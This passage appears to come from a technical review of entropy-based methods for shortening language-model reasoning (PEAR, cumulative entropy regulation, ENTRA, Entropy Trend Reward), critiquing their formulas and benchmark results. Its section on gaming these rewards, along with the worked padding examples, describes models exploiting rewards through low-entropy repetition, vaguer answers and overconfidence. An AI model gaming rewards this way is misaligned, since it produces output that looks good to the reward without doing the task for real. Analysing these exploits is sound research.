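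They list other limits. They tested no closed models, no models with more than 120 billion parameters, and no models from DeepSeek, whose models supplied most of Li and colleagues' evidence. The subsets outside AIME are small, and the retention rates have to be chosen after the trace is finished.

### Why the experiments disagree

| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Candussio and colleagues |
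|---|---|---|---|
| Unit removed | Steps between blank lines | Tokens | Sentences or tokens |
| Entropy kept | High | Low | Each in turn |
| Amount measured in | Steps | Tokens | Tokens |
| Removed text | Replaced by SKIP | Deleted | Deleted |
| Models | DeepSeek 7B and 14B, Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B | Qwen3-4B and 8B | Six, none from DeepSeek |
| Random baseline | 50 problems, one model | None | All models and benchmarks |

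The SKIP placeholder is unlikely to explain the result. Li and colleagues compared it with a generic mask token, the phrase "and then" and plain deletion. With 80% of the steps removed, all four gave 74% accuracy. With 90% removed, SKIP and "and then" gave 70% and the other two gave 68%, a difference of one problem in 50.

How each study measures the amount removed probably matters more. Li and colleagues' random baseline does worse than their entropy rule, but it deletes about twice as much text at the same setting. When both methods delete the same amount, as in Candussio and colleagues' test, random selection does better. Testing the SKIP method on DeepSeek models at equal token budgets would settle this and would take little compute.

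In all three studies, the models may also have copied answers left in the shortened traces. A model often states its answer several times before the end of its trace, so a shortened trace can still contain the answer. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, checked for this in their own compression experiments. A quarter to a half of the accuracy on shortened traces came from restated answers. Once they removed these restatements, none of the methods for scoring tokens beat keeping one random unbroken block of the trace.

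They also show why raw entropy ranks tokens oddly. They split the vocabulary into a list of connectives and formatting marks, the scaffold, and everything else, the content. Entropy then breaks down exactly as

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}$$

where $s$ is the probability that the next token is scaffold, $H_b(s)$ is the entropy of that yes-or-no choice, $H^S$ is the entropy among scaffold tokens and $H^C$ the entropy among content tokens.

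Suppose the next token is "So" or "Therefore" with probability 0.25 each and "12" with probability 0.5. The entropy is 1.04 nats, although "12" is the only candidate for the content. At another position, the model is split evenly between "12" and "7". The entropy there is only 0.69 nats, but this choice decides the answer. A rule that ranks by raw entropy would still put the first position ahead of the second. In the paper's compression tests, ranking by $H^C$ alone gained 2 to 33 points over raw surprisal in all five cases. These gains were measured before the restated answers were removed.

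### Merging predictable tokens instead of deleting them

*Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) uses predictable text to save computation without deciding which parts of a trace can be removed. It gives the model a single token for a phrase such as "Let's check" or "Wait, if", so the same text takes fewer runs of the network.

They distinguish structural tokens, the recurring phrases that organise the reasoning, from organic tokens, the problem-specific content, and describe the structural ones as low in entropy. This is consistent with the finding that "wait" has high entropy, because the choice to begin a phrase with "Wait" is uncertain, while the words that complete the phrase are often predictable. With a merged token, the model still chooses whether to begin the phrase but no longer needs separate runs to complete it.

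Zhao and colleagues first have the model write traces for a large set of training questions. They then apply byte-pair encoding, the standard method for building vocabularies, which repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair of tokens. Here it may also merge across spaces. A filter keeps only certain kinds of phrase, and the 250 most frequent of the remaining phrases become "supertokens". Finally, they rewrite the traces with the supertokens and fine-tune a few layers of the model on them. Each supertoken's vector starts as the average of the vectors of the tokens it combines.

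The supertokens are selected by frequency, and entropy is only checked afterwards, although the paper's subtitle calls them entropy-guided. In 115 million tokens of QwQ-32B traces, the second token of a two-token phrase had 33% lower entropy on average than text outside the phrases. For the later tokens of phrases of 16 tokens or more, the reduction was 79%. Three-token phrases were an exception, with entropy about as high as text outside the phrases. That text averaged 1.27 bits, so the second token of a two-token phrase still averaged about 0.85 bits and was not reliably predictable.

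The phrases cover 15.2% of the tokens, which Zhao and colleagues treat as roughly the maximum saving. That estimate is too high because merging two tokens still leaves one. If most phrases have two tokens, the limit is nearer 7.6%, which is also the saving Zhao and colleagues measured when they re-encoded existing traces.

| Model | Accuracy, original → supertokens | Tokens, original → supertokens |
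|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 63.4 → 64.2% | 10,046 → 9,379 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.7 → 73.0% | 11,638 → 10,910 |
| DeepSeek Llama 70B | 56.4 → 55.9% | 6,541 → 5,789 |

Across five mathematics benchmarks, the mean saving was 8.1%, and responses took about 10% less time on average. Zhao and colleagues ran the right control, the same fine-tuning without new tokens, which changed length by only 0.5%.

The evidence that accuracy is unaffected is weaker than the averages suggest. The paper tested whether each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark stayed within 2 points of the original. Three did, 11 were inconclusive, mostly because AIME is so small, and one failed. In the failed case, the DeepSeek model fell from 78.1% to 74.8% on MATH-500. The paper doesn't establish the cause, but the control model fell to 75.2% on the same benchmark, so the fine-tuning probably caused most of the drop.

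The models also do not always write the same reasoning in fewer tokens. On OlympiadBench, 11.4% of the DeepSeek model's tokens were supertokens, each standing for at least two ordinary ones. The same text would have taken at least 11% more tokens without supertokens, but the model's token count fell by only 0.1%, so it must have written about a tenth more text. With a lighter kind of fine-tuning, Qwen3-30B used supertokens just as often and saved no tokens.

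The 8% saving is much smaller than the 30–45% that Li and colleagues report from deletion on competition mathematics. But the reader still gets the whole trace, and no steps that the model might have needed are removed. There is no evidence so far that the method works outside mathematics, and each model family needs its own phrases and training.

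## Training rewards that penalise high average entropy

Li and colleagues' training reward counted placeholders and did not measure entropy. In October 2025, two other groups included entropy in the reward. Both train with GRPO, and neither reward includes a length term.

Penalising high average entropy can shorten responses indirectly. GRPO compares several responses to the same question, so if the reward falls as average entropy rises, training reinforces the correct responses with the most predictable text. Jiang and colleagues found that high-entropy tokens often mark points where the model goes back to checking its work. Responses with fewer such points tend to have lower entropy and to be shorter, so the model learns to write less. The saving depends on shorter responses having lower entropy, and when a long response has low entropy, the same reward makes the model write more.

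The software computes entropy with the same version of the model that generated the responses, and training treats the result as a fixed score. If entropy fell by the same amount for every response in a group, their advantages would not change. The reward therefore mainly favours responses in which the next token is usually predictable, whereas direct entropy minimisation by fine-tuning sharpens the model's probabilities.

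### Thinking entropy minus answer entropy

Huang and colleagues' Phase Entropy Aware Reward (PEAR) uses the mean token entropy of the thinking phase, $\bar H_{\text{think}}$, and of the answer phase, $\bar H_{\text{answer}}$, excluding the end-of-thinking marker from both.

The penalty is the amount by which thinking entropy exceeds answer entropy, with a coefficient $\alpha$ that sets how much the answer counts:

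$$P = \max(0,\ \bar H_{\text{think}} - \alpha \bar H_{\text{answer}})$$

A correct response earns $\min(1, s - P)$, where $s$ is a base score of at most 1 and $P$ is the entropy penalty, which is never negative. The minimum therefore has no effect. A wrong or unreadable response earns a fixed format score, whatever its entropy. The paper gives no value for either score. If the marker separating the thinking from the answer is missing, the software counts the whole response as thinking and sets the answer entropy to zero, which raises the penalty.

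Huang and colleagues subtract the answer entropy to prevent what they call reward gaming, in which the model lowers entropy everywhere and loses accuracy. The subtraction also means that a less predictable answer phase can raise a response's reward.

Suppose $s$ and $\alpha$ are both 1 and the model gives three correct responses to one question:

| Response | Thinking tokens | Thinking entropy | Answer entropy | Reward | Advantage |
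|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.98 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.75 | −0.39 |
| C | 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +1.37 |

Response C could consist of all the reasoning in A followed by 7,000 tokens of repeated checking that average 0.17 nats. The repetition is more predictable than the reasoning, so it lowers the average entropy and raises the reward. GRPO then reinforces the response that is eight times as long as necessary and makes the short one less likely.

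This happens because the penalty uses average entropy. The thinking tokens have a total entropy of 400 nats in A, 1,050 in B and 1,600 in C, so a penalty on the total would have favoured A. But such a penalty grows with length, and Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising length itself.

This matters most when every response in a group is correct. Entropy alone then determines which responses training reinforces, and small differences in entropy count as much as large ones, just as with a small length penalty. If the group also includes a wrong response with a reward of 0, the advantages of A, B and C become +0.32, +0.47 and +0.90, so training reinforces all three.

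### What PEAR saved

Huang and colleagues trained three models on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, with $\alpha = 1$. They tested the models on GSM8K's separate test set, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. These are averages over the four benchmarks, as accuracy and tokens:

| Model | Original | GRPO, correctness only | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 64.4%, 4,853 | 66.4%, 4,341 | 64.6%, 3,016 |
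| Qwen3-4B | 81.1%, 8,614 | 83.1%, 7,596 | 80.5%, 3,498 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0%, 7,751 | 84.4%, 7,113 | 83.1%, 3,476 |

PEAR's responses are 38–59% shorter than those of the original models, and accuracy changes by less than a point. The middle column is the better comparison because it isolates the effect of the entropy term. Against it, PEAR shortens responses by 31–54% and lowers accuracy by 1.3 to 2.6 points.

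The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so a single AIME problem moves it by 0.8 points. The larger benchmarks are more reliable, and the two Qwen models lost a little accuracy on them. Qwen3-8B fell from 96.1% to 94.5% on GSM8K, a drop of 21 out of 1,319 problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B solved 17 of 30 problems both before and after training, while its average response fell from 16,792 tokens to 5,685. The starting length is above the stated limit of 16,384 tokens, so either the limit or the count is wrong.

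PEAR also saved more tokens than Length-Controlled Policy Optimization, the length-based method. On Qwen3-8B, PEAR cut tokens by 55%, compared with 36% for the length-based method, and its accuracy was 1.8 points higher. However, Huang and colleagues limited the length-based method to 4,000 tokens of context during training, which may have hurt its results. They did not test a plain length penalty tuned to give responses as short as PEAR's, so their results can't show that entropy is a better target than length.

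The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. According to a summary of that version, Huang and colleagues added two benchmarks outside mathematics, GPQA and MMLU, and found savings of 32–57%. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points on the DeepSeek model, fell by 0.6 on Qwen3-4B and barely changed on Qwen3-8B. Training on grade-school arithmetic alone therefore seems to have carried over to other subjects. However, *ERR+* reports smaller savings and much worse results on AIME after retraining the Qwen models with PEAR.

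PEAR made Qwen3-4B's reasoning shorter by reducing both the number of steps and their length. The model wrote fewer than half as many thinking steps on AIME 2024, and tokens per step fell from 50.1 to 35.7, according to the same summary. Since total length fell to 41% of the original, the number of steps must have fallen by roughly 43%. Shorter steps then account for a bit over a third of the compression and fewer steps for the rest.

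The summary also gives results for Qwen3-4B with different values of $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (penalises both phases) | 73.5% | 2,307 |
| 0 (ignores the answer) | 77.4% | 2,843 |
| 0.5 | 78.1% | 3,098 |
| 1 | 80.5% | 3,498 |
| 2 | 79.9% | 3,612 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model needs flexibility in the answer phase. But accuracy and length rise together in every row except the last, which is also what would happen if $\alpha$ simply controlled how strongly the reward shortens the output. Separating the two explanations would require comparing different values of $\alpha$ at the same length. They also say that a high $\alpha$ makes the penalty negligible and returns the model to its original behaviour. At $\alpha = 2$, however, the model still wrote less than half as much as it did after ordinary GRPO, so the penalty was evidently far from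 negligible.

### Explore briefly, then decide

Bin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore Briefly, Then Decide*, start from how entropy develops during a response. They define the Token Entropy Cumulative Average (TECA) as the average entropy of all the tokens so far:

$$\text{TECA}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} H_i$$

On 1,000 grade-school problems that the models answered correctly, this running average rose at the start and then fell or levelled off for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. For Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on, it kept rising to the end, and responses averaged 1,897 tokens, compared with about 250 with thinking off. In one example from the paper, the correct answer appeared about a third of the way through the response.

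Bin and colleagues interpret the rise as exploration and the fall as commitment to an answer. Their method, Cumulative Entropy Regulation, aims to make reasoning models follow the other models' pattern of exploring briefly and then deciding. As evidence that exploration makes responses longer, they cite two studies. In one, training that produced more high-entropy tokens lengthened responses, and in the other, blocking reflection words shortened them. Neither study changed the average entropy without also changing the text, so they support a causal role for those tokens rather than for TECA.

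The reward is segmented, which means that entropy counts only if the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct one earns the average of an accuracy reward of 1 and an entropy reward of $e^{-\text{TECA}}+1$, where TECA is its value at the last token. This simplifies to

$$r = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\text{TECA}}$$

A correct response that ends at 0.2 nats earns 1.41, and one that ends at 0.4 earns 1.34.

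Bin and colleagues add the 1 to the entropy reward to make the model focus more on entropy, but it reduces entropy's relative influence in groups that mix correct and wrong responses. In those groups, it widens the gap between correct and wrong responses by half a point and leaves the differences due to entropy unchanged. When every response in a group is correct, the 1 has no effect because it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean.

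The more important problem is that the reward doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. TECA at the last token is the average entropy of the whole response. Suppose one response averages 0.4 nats in its first half and 0.1 in its second, and another does the reverse. The first explores and then decides, while the second becomes less certain as it goes on. Both end with a TECA of 0.25 and earn the same reward. Like PEAR, the method would favour response C from the worked example.

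### Results of cumulative entropy regulation

Bin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the same GSM8K problems. The table gives accuracy and tokens before and after training:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.8 → 94.1%, 1,349 → 391 | 94.6 → 92.6%, 1,491 → 668 |
| MATH-500 | 65.2 → 64.8%, 4,459 → 2,709 | 65.8 → 65.8%, 4,670 → 3,140 |
| AIME 2024 | 64.4 → 61.1%, 11,344 → 9,216 | 63.3 → 65.6%, 11,248 → 9,172 |
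| AIME 2025 | 48.9 → 51.1%, 12,120 → 9,566 | 46.7 → 53.3%, 12,708 → 9,895 |

Average accuracy was unchanged on the smaller model and rose by 1.7 points on the larger one. But the MATH-500 scores look too low. Huang and colleagues measured 85% and 87% for the same two models on that benchmark, so the scoring here probably rejected many correct answers.

The savings are 55–71% on the easiest benchmark and about 20% on the hardest. Bin and colleagues present this as evidence that the method adapts to difficulty. Similarity to the training data may also explain the pattern, since the easiest benchmark is the one that resembles it, though MATH-500 falls in between and was not part of the training. Average-entropy rewards don't always produce this pattern, as PEAR shortened the same two models' responses more on AIME 2024 than on GSM8K.

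Ordinary GRPO accounted for nearly half of the token savings on the easy problems in GSM8K. Training Qwen3-4B with only the accuracy reward cut its responses from 1,349 tokens to 887, and the full method cut them to 391. On AIME 2024, the accuracy reward alone gave 64.4% accuracy with 10,954 tokens, compared with 61.1% and 9,216 for the full method, so the entropy term cut tokens by 16% but lost three correct answers in 90.

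Removing the segmentation, so that wrong answers also received the entropy reward, lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 94.1% to 91.9% and lengthened responses to 543 tokens. In that version, a wrong answer received a reward of at least 0.5, and more if the model was confident.

The temperature during training also affects response length and accuracy. The main results match the run at temperature 1.5, which makes the model's choices more random. At 0.8, GSM8K responses were longer (606 tokens instead of 391), but accuracy on AIME 2024 was higher (66.7% instead of 61.1%). Bin and colleagues think the model learns the intended pattern more slowly at the lower temperature.

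After training, TECA on GSM8K rose early in the response and dropped later, as intended. On AIME, the trained models' TECA reached higher values than the original models', even though their responses were shorter. Bin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models kept their ability to explore. It also means that lower average entropy can't explain why the AIME responses got shorter.

### ENTRA and the entropy of the finished text

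*ENTRA* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2026) also uses an entropy reward with GRPO, but it trains the model to raise a different kind of entropy, computed from how often each token occurs in the finished text. Text that keeps using the same words has low frequency entropy. The model's uncertainty about the next token affects which tokens are counted but is not otherwise used in the calculation.

A mathematical solution has to repeat its numbers and variable names, and a reward computed over every token would discourage that too. ENTRA therefore tries to exempt important tokens. Ideally, the importance of a token would be its log-probability given the text on both sides of it. By Bayes' rule, this equals the log-probability given the earlier text plus a term for how much the token changes the probability of the later text. The second term is too expensive to compute, so Cai and colleagues approximate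 it with attention, the weights that the network places on earlier tokens when it processes later ones:

$$I(x_i) \approx \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \lambda\mu_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average attention from later tokens to token $i$. The 20% of tokens with the highest scores are exempt. Predictable tokens are scored as important, whereas Li and colleagues treated predictable steps as expendable. A digit that follows from a calculation is therefore likely to be exempt, while a surprising "wait" counts towards the reward.

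$\lambda$ is 2 in the main text but 0.0001 in the training details. With the smaller value, the attention term adds at most 0.0001 to the score, so the importance measure is in practice just the log-probability.

Longer texts can reach higher frequency entropy, so Cai and colleagues divide by the theoretical maximum. That maximum is the logarithm of the text's length, which a text reaches only if no token repeats. If $|T|$ is the length of the question and response together and $k$ is the number of exempt tokens, the reward is

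$$r = \frac{H_{\text{freq}}}{\log(|T|-k)}$$

where $H_{\text{freq}}$ is the frequency entropy of the remaining tokens.

Suppose no tokens are exempt and a text has eight tokens, all different. Its frequency entropy is log 8, or 2.08 nats, and its reward is 1. Writing the same eight tokens twice leaves the frequency entropy at 2.08 but raises the maximum to log 16, so the reward falls to 0.75. Writing them four times lowers it to 0.60.

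This division also makes the reward penalise length indirectly, because the vocabulary of a real text grows much more slowly than its length. If frequency entropy levels off at 5 nats, the reward is 0.72 for a text with 1,000 counted tokens and 0.54 for one with 10,000, even if the longer text has no redundant reasoning.

The reward as printed has no term for correctness, so a short, wrong answer in varied words would earn almost the maximum. Accuracy held up in the experiments, so either the code includes a correctness check that the paper leaves out, or the training, which lasted 200 steps on 1,000 problems, was too brief for the model to exploit the missing term.

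Cai and colleagues trained separate versions for English and Chinese mathematics and tested each on three benchmarks. They compared ENTRA with LC-R1, which rewards brevity directly, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer the shortest of eight samples to the longest. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points, and in length:

| Model and language | ENTRA | LC-R1 | DPO |
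|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, English | +0.5, −38% | −0.1, −46% | −0.6, −34% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | +0.4, −54% | +0.1, −28% | −0.1, −66% |
| Qwen3-4B, English | −0.5, −40% | −0.8, −53% | −0.8, −45% |
| Qwen3-4B, Chinese | +0.2, −50% | −0.3, −52% | −0.9, −78% |

(For LC-R1 on Qwen3-8B in English, the paper prints a loss of 0.93 points, but its own benchmark scores give 0.09.)

ENTRA is the most accurate of the three in every row but never saves the most tokens. The differences in accuracy are at most about a point, so the three seem to be at different points on the same trade-off between accuracy and token savings. The benchmarks are also fairly easy. On MATH-500, the hardest of the English ones, ENTRA lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.2 points, or six problems.

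Cai and colleagues also measure where the correct answer first appears in a response. They multiply the length saved by the share of tokens up to that point and by the share after it. ENTRA scores best on this measure in nearly every case, but the measure is highest when the answer appears halfway through and zero when a model stops as soon as it has the answer.

### How a model can game these rewards

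**Confident repetition.** A model trained to lower its average entropy can add predictable text instead of removing uncertain text. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* reports an extreme case in which the model filled the maximum length with text of almost zero entropy. Repetition also arises without an entropy reward. In *VAGEN* (2025), a study of agents that work from images, the agents repeated sentences that had earned high rewards earlier, even where they no longer fitted, and the entropy of their output fell noticeably. A reward for low average entropy would have reinforced this behaviour. *VAGEN* added a penalty of 0.1 for responses that were both repetitive and wrong.

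PEAR and cumulative entropy regulation give the entropy bonus only for correct answers, so a response that loops endlessly gets no bonus. A response that repeats itself for several thousand tokens before a correct answer could still get it. The evidence against this exploit is that average length fell in both studies, and Bin and colleagues also show that the share of responses reaching the maximum length fell during training. Neither group measured how repetitive the remaining text was. ENTRA's reward would penalise repetition directly, but the model could raise its score with pointless variety. Cai and colleagues checked only accuracy, length and a few example responses.

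Penalising entropy may also make a model overconfident, because the model can lower its entropy by committing to an answer sooner, whether or not it has good reason to. The correctness condition denies the bonus to confident wrong answers, but rewarding confident correct answers may still make the model more confident in general. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that training on rewards unrelated to correctness lowered entropy and made outputs more confident, and that minimising entropy was not enough by itself to improve a model.

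Bin and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes makes the model settle on a wrong answer. To test whether the model had lost ability, they sampled several responses to each problem and counted it as solved if at least one was correct. On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen3-4B stayed within one problem of the original at all four sample sizes, and on GSM8K it was at most 0.5 points lower. This is decent evidence that training didn't remove solutions the model could previously find, which is the risk to exploration that critics of these rewards stress. The test provides little evidence about the model's confidence. The trained model averaged about 565 tokens on GSM8K in this test but 391 in the main results, so these may be different versions.

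Huang and colleagues checked only that accuracy held up and that penalising entropy in both phases reduced it. None of the three papers tested calibration, meaning whether a model that is 80% sure is right about 80% of the time. Poor calibration would also undermine stopping rules that rely on entropy, because wrong answers would no longer have noticeably higher entropy.

**A vaguer final answer** is an exploit specific to PEAR. With $\alpha = 1$, raising the average entropy of the answer phase by 0.1 nats increases the reward as much as lowering that of the thinking phase by 0.1. Raising the answer entropy of Response A above from 0.10 to 0.40 would erase its whole penalty. The answer phase is usually much shorter than the thinking phase, so this requires changing far fewer tokens. The grading software checks only the final result, so the explanation around it could become looser or wordier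 without reducing the reward.

After training, answer entropy rose slightly in Huang and colleagues' models, while thinking entropy fell. They describe the rise as retained flexibility, but the reward also encourages it, and they did not check whether the explanations had become less clear. Cumulative entropy regulation does not encourage higher answer entropy, because it penalises average entropy over the whole response, including the answer.

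## Training rewards for falling entropy

Bin and colleagues wanted models to explore briefly and then decide, but their reward depended only on average entropy, so a model that became less certain as it reasoned could get the same reward. Three methods from 2026 reward the fall in entropy instead. A model can start out uncertain, and even become uncertain again along the way, as long as it is certain by the end.

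Xiong and colleagues, who developed the Entropy Trend Reward, argue that entropy falls during good reasoning, because early steps consider several approaches and later steps follow from the one chosen. High-entropy steps are also often where the model corrects itself, so a penalty on all entropy may teach it to stop checking its work.

### Whether falling entropy means progress

A model can become more certain without becoming more correct. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and two wrong answers 0.3 each, then, after one more step, gives the correct answer 0.1 and one wrong answer 0.9. The entropy over answers has fallen from 1.09 nats to 0.33, but the correct answer is only a quarter as likely as before.

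Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, define when a fall in entropy tracks correctness. The steps that lower the entropy over answers must, on average, raise the probability of the correct answer. They tested 16 open models on four benchmarks. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, did not reliably meet this condition. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning generally strengthened the link between entropy and correctness, but it could weaken when the problems were too hard for the model.

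The training rewards use token entropy, which is less directly tied to the answer. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that signal on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions whose steps people marked as right or wrong. A correct step had a larger fall in entropy than the first wrong step of a faulty solution only 49–53% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Whole solutions gave a clearer signal. On all five models, step entropy fell during correct solutions and ended lower than in incorrect ones, although the fall was weaker for two Qwen3 models on two of the four datasets. Correct solutions come disproportionately from easier problems, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that a reward should score the whole trace rather than each drop in entropy.

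*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that traces are more often correct when the entropy of the trial answer drops earlier. The correlation between the relative position of the drop and accuracy was −0.45 for a 7B DeepSeek model and −0.26 for Qwen3-14B. Problem difficulty also affects this comparison, since the drop comes later on hard problems.

### The Entropy Trend Reward step by step

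The software splits a finished response into $T$ steps at the blank lines and computes an entropy $H_t$ for each step. In the main text, Xiong and colleagues define $H_t$ as the entropy of the single token that comes after step $t$. In an appendix, they define it as the average entropy of the tokens in the step. The difference matters because the first token of a new paragraph is often where the model chooses between continuing and writing "Wait".

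The change at each step is

$$\Delta_t = H_{t-1} - H_t$$

which is positive when entropy falls. The obvious reward is the sum of these changes, but all the intermediate values cancel. If the entropies are 2, 1, 1.5 and 0, the changes are 1, −0.5 and 1.5, and their sum is 2, the first entropy minus the last. A smooth fall and a series of spikes get the same reward if they start and end at the same values.

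To make the path matter, Xiong and colleagues carry part of each change forward:

$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad S_1 = 0, \qquad R = \sum_{t=2}^{T} S_t$$

The momentum $\gamma$ is 0.9, so each step keeps 90% of the trend so far and adds its own change. A wrong answer earns −1 and a correct one earns $1 + \lambda R$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy term.

Here are three traces whose entropy falls from 2 to 0:

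| Trace | Plain sum | Momentum sum |
|---|---|---|
| One drop from 2 to 0, then stop | 2 | 2.0 |
| The same drop, then nine flat steps at 0 | 2 | 13.0 |
| Ten equal drops of 0.2 | 2 | 8.3 |

In the second trace, the trend is 2 after the drop, then 1.8, 1.62 and so on, and each value adds to the reward. Nine paragraphs of perfectly predictable padding therefore make the reward more than six times as large. Xiong and colleagues argue that the shortening occurs because further steps add to the reward only while entropy keeps falling. Under their formula, however, a step adds to the reward as long as the trend is positive, and a step with no change in entropy keeps 90% of the trend.

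Rearranging the sum makes the incentives easier to see:

$$R = \sum_{k=2}^{T} \gamma^{T-k}(H_1 - H_k)$$

The reward adds up how far each step's entropy is below the first step's, giving later steps more weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it equals ten times the first step's entropy minus a running average at the end of the trace, where the multiplier applies to the whole difference. That average mostly covers about the last 20 steps.

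The incentive to pad is therefore limited. In the example, the reward can never exceed 20 and reaches 18 after 21 flat steps, so a trace of 100 steps gains almost nothing from further padding. However, entropy changes in the middle of a long trace also have little effect on the reward. A one-step entropy spike of 1 nat lowers the reward by 1 at the last step and by 0.005 if it happens 50 steps earlier. The momentum sum was supposed to penalise repeated spikes, but in long traces it barely penalises most of them.

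A model could also raise its reward by making its first step less predictable. In a long trace, each extra 0.1 nats of entropy in that step adds about 1 to $R$. Neither the pseudocode nor the appendices divide the sum by length, and the paper gives no value for $\lambda$.

### Results of the Entropy Trend Reward

Xiong and colleagues trained on 7,000 fairly hard mathematics problems, with five responses to each. They report averages over AMC 2023, AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. O1-Pruner is a method that rewards shorter responses directly:

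| Model | Original | O1-Pruner | PEAR | Entropy Trend Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 58.1%, 8,500 | 66.9%, 4,800 | 69.8%, 5,100 | 68.0%, 2,800 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5%, 8,700 | 68.0%, 3,600 | 77.2%, 6,700 | 77.1%, 4,400 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0%, 8,900 | 76.3%, 4,000 | 74.6%, 7,600 | 79.1%, 5,100 |

The Entropy Trend Reward shortened responses by 43% to 67% and raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points. It produced much shorter responses than PEAR, the average-entropy reward, though PEAR was trained at a tenth of the learning rate. On the two Qwen models, O1-Pruner's responses were even shorter but less accurate.

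Responses also got shorter on programming tasks, which were not part of the training. On HumanEval, the DeepSeek model's responses shrank from 3,976 tokens to 1,058, and its accuracy stayed at 75%.

Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from finishing within the token limit. Responses could have at most 16,384 tokens, and the original DeepSeek model averaged 11,300 on GPQA, where it scored 24.2%, slightly below guessing. In one of the paper's examples from that benchmark, the original model reached the limit, while the trained model reasoned for 940 tokens and answered correctly. Any training that makes a model stop before the limit would raise such a score, even if it didn't improve the reasoning.

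After training, entropy fell more consistently from step to step, as measured by the rank correlation between step number and entropy. The reward is meant to produce this, but shorter traces tend to show a stronger fall even without it.

### The ablations

Xiong and colleagues tried several variants on the DeepSeek 7B model. These are averages over the four benchmarks:

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
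|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1% | 8,500 |
| Entropy Trend Reward | 68.0% | 2,700 |
| No momentum (first entropy minus last) | 63.4% | 7,100 |
| No correctness reward | 49.2% | 1,000 |
| Every token treated as a step | 56.3% | 1,500 |
| Average entropy minimised | 62.5% | 2,700 |
| Average entropy maximised | 5.1% | 15,700 |

Without the correctness reward, the model wrote short, often wrong answers. Treating every token as a step also shortened responses too much. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to noise, since the entropy of single tokens mostly reflects word choice.

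Minimising average entropy directly produced responses as short as those from the trend reward. Xiong and colleagues write that it did not improve accuracy. This is true of AMC and AIME, but accuracy on GPQA rose from 24.2% to 38.3%, slightly above the 37.4% reached with the trend reward. Average accuracy across the benchmarks was 5.6 points higher with the trend reward, but 5.2 of those points come from solving three more AMC problems and four more AIME problems. On MATH-500, the largest benchmark, the model trained with the trend reward solved 12 more of the 500 problems. This is weak evidence that rewarding falling entropy works better than rewarding low entropy.

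The reward for minimising entropy led the model to write fewer but longer steps, with far fewer words such as "wait" and "check". The trend reward kept a moderate amount of self-correction and saved tokens mainly by shortening each step. The shorter steps fit the trend reward's formula, which counts steps but ignores their length, so splitting the same text into more paragraphs can raise the reward.

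Maximising entropy made the traces run to the length limit and almost eliminated correct answers. We can learn little about reasoning from this result, because the easiest way to raise entropy is to write nearly random text, which rarely reaches an answer.

Minimising entropy directly is also risky without a correctness reward. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a small Qwen model trained only to lower its entropy ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt. Stronger models avoided this at first but were prone to collapse later. By contrast, *ERR+* cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which entropy minimisation alone improved accuracy, so the outcome seems to depend on the starting model and the length of training.

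The choice of momentum also affected accuracy. On AIME, accuracy was 26.7% (8 problems) at a momentum of 0.8 and 56.7% (17 problems) at 0.9. Such a small change in the reward should not have so large an effect, and the paper does not report repeated training runs, so much of the difference may be chance. Xiong and colleagues compared these values on the same benchmarks they use for their main results, which probably inflates the results at 0.9 somewhat.

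### What else could explain the shortening

Three of the ablations are hard to reconcile with the formula as printed.

- **No correctness reward.** If the trend reward pays for padding, a model trained on it alone should write more. Its responses shrank by 88%.
- **Tokens as steps.** The reward then depends almost entirely on the entropy of the first token and of the last few dozen. It contains nearly no information about the rest of the trace, but training with it cut responses by 82%.
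- **Momentum of 0.5.** This puts half the weight on the last step, so the reward is close to the version without momentum. That version shortened responses by 16%, while momentum of 0.5 shortened them by 63%.

The simplest explanation is that the code divides the sum by the number of steps or adjusts for length in some other way. Dividing by the number of changes would give the three example traces rewards of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.83, so stopping right after the drop would get the highest reward. In long traces, this would strongly penalize additional steps. Comparing the formula with the released code would show whether this is right.

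Another possibility is that the formula penalises length when entropy rises. Before training, the correlation between step number and entropy was positive or near zero, so many traces probably had a negative reward. If the first step has an entropy of 0.2 and all later steps 0.5, the sum is −0.57 for three steps, −1.95 for 11 and −3.0 for 100, so the penalty is smaller for shorter traces. But the sums for 50 and 100 steps differ by only about 0.02, so this can't easily explain how training shortened very long traces.

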